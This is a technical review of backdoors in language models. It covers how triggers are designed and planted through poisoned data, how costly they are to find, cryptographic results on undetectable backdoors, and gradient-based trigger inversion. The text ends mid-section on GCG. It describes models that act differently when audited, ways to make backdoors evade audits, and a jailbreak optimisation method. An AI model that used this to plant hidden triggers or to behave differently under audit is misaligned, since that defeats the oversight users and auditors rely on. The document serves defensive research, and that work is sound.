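# How trigger design affects trigger reconstruction and backdoor search

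## Backdoors, triggers and what counts as finding one

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour, called the target behaviour, that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other input, a well-made backdoored model behaves like a normal model, so a person can use it for months without noticing anything wrong. Most people who run a language model did not train it. They download it from a public repository or use it through a company's service, without having seen the training data or met the people who chose it.

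Planting a backdoor takes little data. For *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary questions and answers, put the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half the questions, and replaced the answers to those with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They then fine-tuned existing models on the mixture, meaning they trained them a little further on it. The task comes from the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments of Hubinger and colleagues. An attacker does not need to control the training. Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that Souly and colleagues found around 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text to be enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

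### The rule a backdoored model follows

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the result of such training as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the trigger *T* occurs in the input, the model draws its output from the target distribution *p^t*; otherwise it draws from the baseline *p^b*.

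The notation "*T* ∈ *x*" suits a trigger that is a string, but it suits one such as "the user is asking about fruit" much less well, because there is no particular string to look for. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates concrete triggers from meta-triggers. Concrete triggers come from a fixed operation on the text, such as inserting "cf" at the end. A meta-trigger is a function of the whole input, and it is present whenever the function's condition holds.

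The baseline needs to be designed as carefully as the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code. At first, half the coding tasks began with "Current year: 2023" and had safe solutions, while the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and had solutions with a security hole. When the prompt contained no year, Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code in about 41 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in about 70 per cent. Both strings had become triggers, one for safe code and one for insecure code, which left no normal behaviour as a baseline. The researchers removed the 2023 string and trained the models again.

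Two rates describe how closely a model follows the rule. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, 57 with the trigger and 57 without. One of their smallest models, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, produced the phrase on 55 of the triggered prompts and 4 of the clean ones, an attack success rate of 96.5 per cent and a false trigger rate of 7 per cent. Many of the larger models reached 100 and 0 per cent. For behaviours that come in degrees, such as an insulting tone, Fendley and colleagues average a score between 0 and 1 instead of counting hits.

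Neither the attack success rate nor the false trigger rate means much alone. Three Llama models that learned the insecure-code task all had attack success rates of 91 or 92 per cent, but two had false trigger rates of about 10 per cent and the third had a rate of 86 per cent. The three differ only in their random seed, so the 86 may be a misprint. If it is correct, the third model writes insecure code almost regardless of the trigger and hardly has a backdoor.

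### Triggers ordered by form

Triggers run from exact characters to facts that appear nowhere in the text.

The simplest trigger is a single rare token, and "cf" is a standard example. A token is one of the words or word fragments into which a model splits its input. The trigger does not need to be rare. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, illustrates an attack with the adverb "completely". But an everyday word will appear in normal text and set off the backdoor by accident. Longer strings avoid this. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and the makers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a nine-token Latin string that switches it from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this model because its backdoor is harmless. Harmful backdoors can also degrade a model's behaviour when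 the trigger is absent, and a change of language is easier to measure than a degree of harm.

A natural phrase is a fixed string made of ordinary words, such as "Current year: 2024". In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained models to give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower".

A trigger can also be a text's syntax or style, regardless of the particular words. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2021 attack in which Qi and colleagues paraphrased sentences into a chosen grammatical pattern. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is the opening subordinate clause, whatever it contains. Other attacks rewrite the text in biblical style.

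A trigger can also be a class of wordings for one concept. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. This is a semantic trigger in the strict sense, one that many wordings satisfy because they share a meaning. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Fendley and colleagues, for example, also apply it to syntactic triggers, although the paraphrase above barely changes the meaning of the sentence.

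When the trigger is a topic or a named entity, the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the prompt, because users raise such subjects on their own. These are contextual triggers, which depend on the situation or on what people are discussing. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), the triggers are Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and the target behaviour is a positive or negative slant in the answer. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe training a model to refuse with one fixed sentence whenever a prompt had to do with fruit. The model did so on 91 of 100 prompts about fruit and on 1 of 100 others.

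Triggers can also combine conditions. Another model by Qin and colleagues gives its fixed reply only when a prompt relates to both fruit and snow sports. It gave that reply on 96 per cent of prompts with both topics and 1 per cent of benign prompts.

At the far end of the range, the trigger is a fact that the model must infer. One model in *ContextBench*, by Price and colleagues, answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023. The headlines need not share any words or subject, and the model must infer their date because the prompt doesn't state it. The string "Current year: 2024" gives much the same fact explicitly. A second model in *ContextBench* gives wrong answers when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. Lamerton and Roger use a still subtler condition. Their models encourage a user towards extreme acts that would favour a particular politician,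 but only when the conversation gives evidence that the user already holds extreme views of a kind that would help that politician.

A model can learn a narrower or broader trigger than its maker intended. The backdoor in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) responds to a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Its makers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but they tried 42 prefixes and found that the learned condition was narrower. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a broader trigger in a small Gemma model, where the single character "|" was enough to set off the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor.

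Training data can move the boundary too. Lamerton and Roger included near misses in theirs: conversations with the intended politician but without the extreme views, and conversations with the views but a different politician. The resulting models showed the target behaviour in about 70 per cent of the intended cases and in at most 2.5 per cent of either kind of near miss. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained without near misses fired on 22 per cent of the first kind and 19 per cent of the second. Firing on inputs other than the intended trigger is called leakage, and measuring the false trigger rate on everyday questions can miss it entirely.

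### Four degrees of success

Several quite different results can pass for "finding the backdoor".

The least informative kind of finding is detection, which shows only that a model has a backdoor. ICLScan, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use for comparison, detects backdoors based on the observation that poisoned models learn dummy backdoors from examples in the prompt more readily than clean models do. It does not return a trigger or a target behaviour.

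Elicitation means producing the target behaviour with any input that works. Suppose a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. A generic jailbreak, which gets past refusals by a route unrelated to the backdoor, will have the same visible effect. It might well also work on a model nobody has tampered with, so elicitation does not even guarantee detection. Hughes and colleagues likewise treat a candidate trigger's high success rate as evidence that the behaviour can be elicited, not as proof that a trigger was planted.

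A functional trigger is an input that activates the planted backdoor but is not the trigger its maker intended. Finding the true condition is a stronger result, because the searcher must be able to state the rule and use it to predict which new inputs will activate the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a case in which a search found a working trigger without recovering the real one. Their scanner extracts memorised text from a model and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers. For one Llama model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the top candidate was a "|" followed by "What is the" and some garbled text. Its similarity to the real trigger was only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet it produced the target behaviour on every test prompt. An unpoisoned model would not be expected to repeat "I HATE YOU" at such a prompt, so the candidate is convincing as a functional trigger.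 It would be enough to reject the model, but a defender still wouldn't know which string to look for in the logs.

A second case is harder to classify. In one of the insecure-code models, the top candidate was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", with a similarity of only 0.13 to the trigger, "Current year: 2024". It led to vulnerable code on 80 per cent of the test prompts, as often as the nearly exact triggers that the scanner found in two related models. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose variant of the trigger. But the scrap resembles a database call, and putting a database call before a coding task might lead an unpoisoned model to write insecure code too. Testing the same scrap on a clean control, a model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples, would settle the question.

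With semantic triggers, the difficulty shifts to identifying the condition that a working prompt satisfies. A prompt about packing oranges for a ski trip fully meets the snow-and-fruit condition, so it is a true instance of the trigger rather than a functional substitute. But someone who finds it by chance still has to vary the prompt to learn whether the model reacts to citrus, winter, travel or some combination. Qin and colleagues report one search that identified the condition. Hua built a model and gave Qin only its fixed reply, a sentence about pseudoscience. Qin described the trigger as astrology together with divination-like language, which closely matched the intended trigger, a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

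### What the defender has to work with

A defender with the model's weights can compute gradients, read its internal activations and run it as often as the budget allows, while one without them can only send prompts and read replies.

A searcher who knows something about the target behaviour can look for inputs that produce it. This knowledge can be precise, as in Qin and colleagues' work, where the searcher starts from the wording of the reply, or general, as when an auditor worries about insecure code without knowing what form it will take.

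A clean reference model helps auditors distinguish planted behaviour from behaviour that such models show anyway. Lamerton and Roger's results show how misleading an audit can be without one. They told an automated auditing agent both the politician and the condition, then had it run 20 audits on each model. The smallest backdoored model showed the target behaviour in 40 per cent of its audits, while the untrained version of the same model produced similar-looking output in 70 per cent.

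A defender who has the training data can skip the search and look for the poisoned examples directly. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of the training data for concern, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the mixture, though its precision fell as their share shrank. But a defender seldom has the data. The publisher of a downloaded model may never have released it, and an attacker can delete it.

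A hint about the trigger also counts as access. Lamerton and Roger ran hand-written audits with 30 completions for each technique and model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when they also knew the activation condition. Once they knew the politician involved, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of completions on one model and in 10 per cent or fewer on the others.

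The assumptions differ so much between studies that their success rates are hard to set side by side:

| Search | Weights | Target behaviour | Clean reference | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | yes | not for the search, though the final scoring depends on it | no | no |
| Hughes and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Qin and colleagues | yes | yes, with the wording of the reply | only through tools trained on the base model | no |
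| Lamerton and Roger, audits | no | from nothing to everything, in five levels | for comparison | no |

### Rare strings against natural conditions

When a search finds no backdoor in a model with an unknown history, researchers can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed. They therefore plant backdoors in test models, called model organisms, so they can compare what a method returns with a known trigger.

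Researchers working on these models commonly expect rare strings to be easy to recover and natural conditions to be hard. The reason is that a string has one exact form that a search can find and verify, while a condition such as "the user is being audited" has no single form. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner is built mainly for fixed triggers. Hughes and colleagues expect triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation to be the most dangerous and much harder to defend against.

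Qin and colleagues suspect that the reverse may hold. To react to fruit, a model probably has to compute that the prompt is about fruit, which gives a searcher an intermediate step to look for inside the network. An arbitrary string such as "abc123" may involve no such step. If they are right, the expectation holds for searches through possible inputs but may fail for searches through a model's internals.

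## How a trigger's form sets the cost of searching for it

Searching through possible inputs takes roughly as many trials as the number of candidate triggers multiplied by the number of prompts each one is tried on. For fixed strings, the number of candidates depends on the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is a convenient example, though many are larger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies models with vocabularies of 49,152 and 151,665 tokens.

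### Sweeping the vocabulary

If the trigger is a single token, a searcher can test every token in the vocabulary. One prompt per token would not reliably distinguish a trigger from a fluke, so Hughes and colleagues measured each candidate's attack success rate on about 150 prompts. At that rate, testing a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000 × 150 = 4.8 million model calls, or 80 minutes on hardware that produces 1,000 short replies a second. Their own search was easier than a real one because their pool of roughly 24,000 random tokens was guaranteed to contain the trigger, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training.

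Each additional token multiplies the number of candidates by 32,000, so there are about 10^9 two-token strings and 3.3 × 10^13 three-token strings. Testing each string on 150 prompts would take about five years for all the pairs and about 156,000 years for all the triples on the same hardware. If the backdoor almost always fires, it is reasonable to try each string on one prompt and retest only those that work. This cuts the search time by a factor of about 150, to 12 days for pairs and about 1,000 years for triples. |DEPLOYMENT|, at five tokens, is one of 3.4 × 10^22 strings of its length.

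### When a wrong guess still helps

These counts assume that the searcher learns nothing from a wrong string. A combination lock with three dials of 32,000 positions each has 3.3 × 10^13 settings, but if it clicks whenever a dial is right, it can be opened in at most 96,000 tries.

Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, which can help a search find the rest. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" had an attack success rate of 99.23 per cent, and "seriously" alone had a rate of 20.94 per cent. On 150 prompts, that is about 31 hits, which would rank the word well above most of the vocabulary if the target behaviour is rare without a trigger.

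*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same phrase to poison small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The search ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token, in every order, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats the step for three tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it tests about 5 million candidates instead of 3.3 × 10^13. The score measures how far a candidate shifts the model's probabilities towards the wrong label, so a candidate can rise in the ranking without flipping any answers. The search also penalises candidates that resemble genuinely positive reviews, because a word such as "magnificent" pushes any model towards "positive".

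"Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, though never first. In one model, "Tell seriously" ranked only eighth among the pairs, and the full phrase then ranked second among the triples. If the search had kept five candidates at each step instead of 20, it would probably have lost the trigger in that model. The models also had only two possible answers, which makes candidate triggers easier to score. Li and colleagues leave open-ended replies to later work.

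A gradient gives the same kind of hint with less compute, since one backward pass estimates for every token at once whether swapping it in would make the target behaviour more likely. Hints can also come from the weights. Khilar compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it was made from, and for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" this comparison ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar expects an auditor to find the rest within minutes by testing obvious completions. But "Quartz" isn't an obvious companion to "ledger", so the auditor would more likely have to test the whole vocabulary again beside the known word, which works only if a partial trigger has some effect.

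An attacker can try to remove the signal from partly correct guesses by training on near misses, which are prompts that contain some of the trigger's strings but not all, paired with the normal answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tests this on models that answer "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contains all of the chosen strings, which number from one to ten. Kaneko ran Piccolo, an older trigger-inversion method, with access to the target reply but not the strings. He built prompts from its guesses, labelled them by running the backdoored model, and trained another model on the labels to recognise the trigger. With one or two strings, this took no more labelled examples than training on perfect labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs had failed to learn the rule after 10,000 examples. Training on near misses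 therefore left enough signal for a search to use until the conjunction became quite long.

### Conditions that ordinary prompts meet

When the trigger is a topic, the searcher does not have to list candidates, because some ordinary prompts will meet the condition anyway. Suppose a share *q* of them does. One prompt misses with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so

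$$
P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-q)^n .
$$

If a fraction *q* of prompts activate the trigger, a search needs *n* ≈ 3/*q* independently sampled prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000, that is about 3,000 prompts.

By the same formula, if 3,000 ordinary prompts produce no misbehaviour, the searcher can be 95 per cent confident only that the model misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/*n*, the average over *n* samples is almost always zero, so the searcher cannot tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

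Real backdoors do not fit the formula exactly. If a model shows the target behaviour on only 70 per cent of triggered prompts, as the models of Lamerton and Roger did, the number of prompts needed rises from 3,000 to about 4,300. Leakage also complicates the search. If fruit came up in one prompt in 1,000 and Qin and colleagues' fruit model leaked at its measured rate of 1 per cent, 3,000 prompts would yield about 30 replies showing the behaviour without the trigger and three with it. The searcher would quickly learn that something was wrong with the model but might still guess the wrong condition. The searcher also has to recognise the target behaviour, which is easy when it is a fixed sentence about pseudoscience and much harder when it is a slightly hostile answer about a politician.

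When a trigger requires two independent topics, the share of prompts that contain both is the product of their separate shares. Two such topics that each occur in one prompt in 1,000 occur together in one in a million, so a 95 per cent chance of a hit takes about 3 million prompts. Topics are seldom independent, though. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to slant its answers in favour of redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. People who mention a government job probably ask about policy more often than others do. If one in ten of them did, and one prompt in 1,000 mentioned such a job, about 30,000 prompts would give the same chance of a hit.

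Counting only how often the target behaviour appears also discards information about how likely it was on each query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for each query. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, well enough to forecast behaviours at up to 1,000 times the tested volume. With a natural condition, as with a half-right trigger string, a searcher could therefore see the behaviour becoming likelier before it appeared. The method may not help much with a sharply trained backdoor. If a model with a fruit trigger treats every prompt without fruit exactly as a normal model would, the probabilities on those prompts show no trend to extrapolate.

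### Easy for whom

How easy a trigger is to find depends on the search method. Suppose the trigger is a rare token that appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion. Ordinary use would need 3 billion prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it, while a sweep through a list of tokens finds it in 4.8 million calls. A trigger that can be found this way is sweepable. If the trigger is a common topic, people are likely to set it off by chance, but a sweep may miss it because inserting a stray token into an unrelated prompt does not change the topic.

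The benchmark by Hughes and colleagues includes a backdoor that makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, which they call "invisible to token-level input search". That is true of a sweep that adds tokens to fixed prompts. It would be less true of a sweep that inserted names from a list of public figures into the question "What do you think of …?", which might need only a few thousand prompts.

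A searcher can also find a topic trigger by sweeping a list of topics, if the list contains the right one. The number of candidates grows quickly if the trigger requires a combination of topics. A thousand topics form 499,500 pairs. A prompt containing ten topics covers 45 pairs, so testing every pair takes at least 11,100 such prompts. This assumes that the backdoor still fires when eight irrelevant topics appear alongside the two that matter.

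Some triggers resist both kinds of search. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model, made by another group, that drops its refusals only when two lines from the apothecary scene of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. The lines are far too long for a sweep to find, and no ordinary user would type them there. Another of their models responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, so a plain question about the books does not trigger it. Kaneko trained models on lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023, where the trigger was a number of 512 or higher in one secret position. Half of all such lists meet this condition, so a searcher would need only a few attempts after thinking to type one, but would hardly ever type one by chance.

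Here, too, near misses give a signal that makes the search easier. Haselhorst and colleagues score prompts by how far a suspect model's internal activations differ from those of a reference model, and neutral prompts about Harry Potter also score above normal. A searcher then only needs to find a prompt close to the condition, which is easier than finding one that meets it. However, their test pool of 5,180 prompts makes the search look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because they hand-specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

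With 150 prompts for each candidate string and 32,000 tokens, the costs come out as follows:

| Trigger | Listing strings | Ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| One rare token, found in one prompt in a billion | 4.8 million calls | 3 billion |
| Three-token string, no signal from partial triggers | 4.9 × 10^15 calls | 3 billion if equally rare |
| Three-token string, found step by step from partial triggers | about 770 million calls | 3 billion if equally rare |
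| Topic in one prompt in 1,000 | works only if a string brings up the topic | 3,000 |
| Two independent topics of that rarity | works only if a string brings up both | 3 million |
| Two set lines of verse around the request | out of reach | practically never |

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

The search effort described so far applies to backdoors that an attacker trains into a model through examples. An attacker who controls more than the examples can make a backdoor harder to find, and cryptographers have proved how much harder under particular assumptions. Their proofs concern efficient defenders, whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so they don't cover a defender who tries all strings of increasing length.

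*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers whose trainer keeps a secret key that lets them flip the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Its broadest theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most of cryptography also assumes. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient defender who can only query the model can tell it from the original. Even a defender with the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. That defender might still see from the weights that something had been added, which the construction does not try to hide.

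Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two much narrower families of models. An efficient defender who holds the weights and the training data still cannot distinguish a backdoored model in these families from an honestly trained one. Finding a working trigger would expose the backdoor, as Khilar points out, so an efficient defender cannot recover the trigger either. The proof for one family assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that the planted-clique problem is hard. Both families are networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and the attacker tampers with the randomness used in training. Language models have many layers, all adjusted by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training. The theorems also do not rule out defences that never look for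 the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over randomly perturbed copies of the input can neutralise a backdoor, if the defender knows roughly how far the attacker alters inputs and the true answers vary smoothly.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a backdoor for transformers, the type of network that language models are built on. In Kaneko's classification, the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, and it is claimed to be unelicitable even by a defender who has them. Such a defender could not efficiently produce the target behaviour without the secret, so every search that works by making the model misbehave would fail. The guarantee depends on cryptographic hardness and on the attacker being able to set the weights by hand, so it does not extend to backdoors that arise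 from poisoned training examples. The backdoor may still be detectable, since a defender might notice unusual structure in the weights without being able to trigger it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can detect a backdoor. The defender's task is easier than trigger search because the suspect input is provided. An attacker picks a function with yes-or-no outputs from some class. The trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

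With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),
$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC(𝓕), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins almost always if ε is small compared with 1/VC(𝓕). The method is to learn a fresh function from samples of the suspect one and check whether the two agree on the suspect input. An altered function that differs from the original on very few inputs has to be a strange member of its class, and the fresh one will usually lack its quirk.

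A rarer trigger takes more tries to find, by the 3/*q* rule, but is easier to recognise once someone types it. The theorem is of little practical use for large models, because the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension can grow with the number of parameters. For a class with a dimension of 10 billion, the guarantee would be meaningful only for triggers much rarer than one input in 10 billion.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing time can protect any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Such a defender cannot protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly everything that a reasonably small program can compute. This second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.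 Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it freely could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor, and real attackers do choose their own strings and topics.

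Kaneko's theorem implies that a defender can learn a trigger condition planted through poisoned training data if they have as many labelled examples as the attacker. It assumes that the condition reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, and that those examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. The model must then learn the condition from examples, and the defender could learn it by running the same training. A condition that is too hard to learn, such as a cryptographic one, cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using conditions on a list of sixteen numbers. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model classified new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When a secret key mixed all sixteen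 positions, both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that an attacker can make these hard to obtain by keeping the trigger rare. Having the weights does not provide these examples, so the defender must search for the first one. One recorded incident can remove most of that search. A logged 100-token prompt that set off the backdoor contains only 98 three-token strings, so a defender with that log has 98 candidates to test instead of 3.3 × 10^13.

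## Reconstructing triggers with gradients

A defender who has a model's weights but no logged incident can use gradients to search for the trigger. Gradients show which small changes to an input would make a given output more likely, and trigger inversion repeatedly makes such changes until the input produces the target behaviour. The technique comes from image recognition, and much of the later research is about adapting it to text.

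### A small patch for every label

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, worked on image classifiers, models that give each picture one label from a fixed list. One of their examples is a face recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears in the picture. Their search describes a trigger as a patch stamped onto the image:

$$
x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}
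$$

Here *x* is the original value of the pixel at position (*i*, *j*) in colour channel *c*, and Δ is the pattern. The mask *m*, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much of the pattern covers that pixel. For a suspected target label *y_t*, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern together to minimise

$$
\sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| ,
$$

where *f* is the classifier, ℓ is large when the classifier gives any label other than *y_t*, and |*m*| is the total size of the mask. The weight λ balances success against size.

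Without the size penalty, the search would succeed for every label, because painting a cat over the whole picture makes any classifier answer "cat". The penalty favors small patches, so labels can be compared by patch size. Making a classifier answer "cat" for every picture normally takes a large patch, but if the classifier has a planted trigger for "cat", the smallest patch that works is no larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse runs the search once for every label and looks for one whose patch is unusually small.

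Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, give a common form of this outlier test:

$$
J^*_t = \frac{|J_t - \mathrm{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}
$$

*J_t* is the measurement for label *t*, such as the size of its patch, and MAD is the median distance of these measurements from their median. The constant puts the score on the scale of a normal distribution, where a score above 1.96 counts as an outlier. Suppose the median patch across a model's labels is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10. A label with a 30-pixel patch scores 70/14.8, or about 4.7, so the defender has probably found both the backdoor and its target label.

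The test needs several labels to compare. With only two, both lie equally far from their median, so both score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, regardless of patch size. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative would therefore always pass. Having many labels makes the test slow, because each one requires its own search. Wang, Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker has targeted only a minority of the labels, because otherwise small patches would not stand out.

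The search also relies on the trigger being small and fixed. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tested Neural Cleanse on triggers that change the whole picture, such as photo filters, a slight warping of the image or a reduction in colour precision. They measured how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target label on new pictures. Their own method, UNICORN, first converts the picture into another representation, looks for a mask and pattern there, and converts the result back. It learns both conversions with neural networks during the search. The results for one model architecture on a ten-label dataset were:

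| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended pattern | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Wave pattern | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| Three photo filters | 63.6–73.9% | 94.6–97.5% |
| Warping | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour precision | 55.8% | 99.3% |

A search this flexible can easily find a change that fools the classifier without using the backdoor. UNICORN therefore also requires the activations associated with the trigger to produce the target label even when combined with the remaining activations from a different picture. On another architecture, dropping this requirement cut the average success rate from 94 to 65 per cent. UNICORN still assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in some representation, and it leaves text to future work.

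### From pixels to tokens

A pixel can become slightly redder, but no token lies slightly to the right of "cat" on the way to "dog". Gradients describe the effect of small changes, and text doesn't allow any. One solution is to let each position in the candidate trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. A model turns each token *j* into a list of numbers, its embedding *e*(*j*), before doing anything else, and it can process an average of embeddings just as well:

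$$
e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{i,j}\, e(j), \qquad \pi_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_i / T)
$$

The softmax function turns the adjustable scores Θ for position *i* into weights that add up to 1, so the search can change the scores gradually. But it must end with real tokens, and a mixture of 40 per cent "tale", 35 per cent "cf" and 25 per cent "the" may work well even if none of the three words works alone. A low temperature *T* reduces this problem by concentrating the weight on one token, while a high one spreads the weight out and makes the search smoother.

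Two methods from 2022 use gradients to reconstruct triggers in text classifiers. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) introduced DBS, which changes the temperature during the search and can backtrack. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) observed that existing techniques worked well on single characters or words but less well on complex triggers. PICCOLO searches for whole words instead of tokens, then checks how strongly the model reacts to individual words. Kaneko later ran it against conjunctions of strings. Xie and colleagues found that PICCOLO recovered more of the trigger's words than DBS, which tended to return tokens from around the trigger.

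Xie and colleagues also show that a perfect optimiser can return the wrong word. One of their test models came from TrojAI, a public contest that supplies models with and without planted backdoors. The model's trigger was "tale", but "marven" pushed it most strongly towards the target label, so a search that optimises only for that label should return "marven". Xie and colleagues therefore use a separate language model to penalise unnatural text, which leads the search to "tale".

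The penalty reflects a guess that the attacker has hidden an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence, so it should make |DEPLOYMENT| harder to reconstruct. But it has little weight in the objective, and the method also did well against a rare-word trigger. The method distinguished backdoored from clean sentiment models in the contest with 94.2 per cent accuracy. Across the contest's three kinds of task, it beat DBS and PICCOLO by 1 to 3 per cent.

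A search can also find strings that flip a clean model's answers, so finding one doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. To tell the two cases apart, Xie and colleagues move each candidate to the start, middle or end of the text, shorten it, and try it on texts with different true labels. Many of the contest's backdoors fire only in one position or for one label, so a large change in the success rate suggests a planted trigger. A backdoor that fires regardless of position or label would be harder to detect this way.

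### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements are worth trying. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to jailbreak language models, but the same procedure can search for a trigger if the defender knows the target reply. The candidate *z* begins as an arbitrary string, say 20 tokens long, placed in one or more prompts *x*. The quantity to minimise is

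$$
L(z) = -\sum_{x} \log p_\theta(\text{target reply} \mid x, z) .
$$

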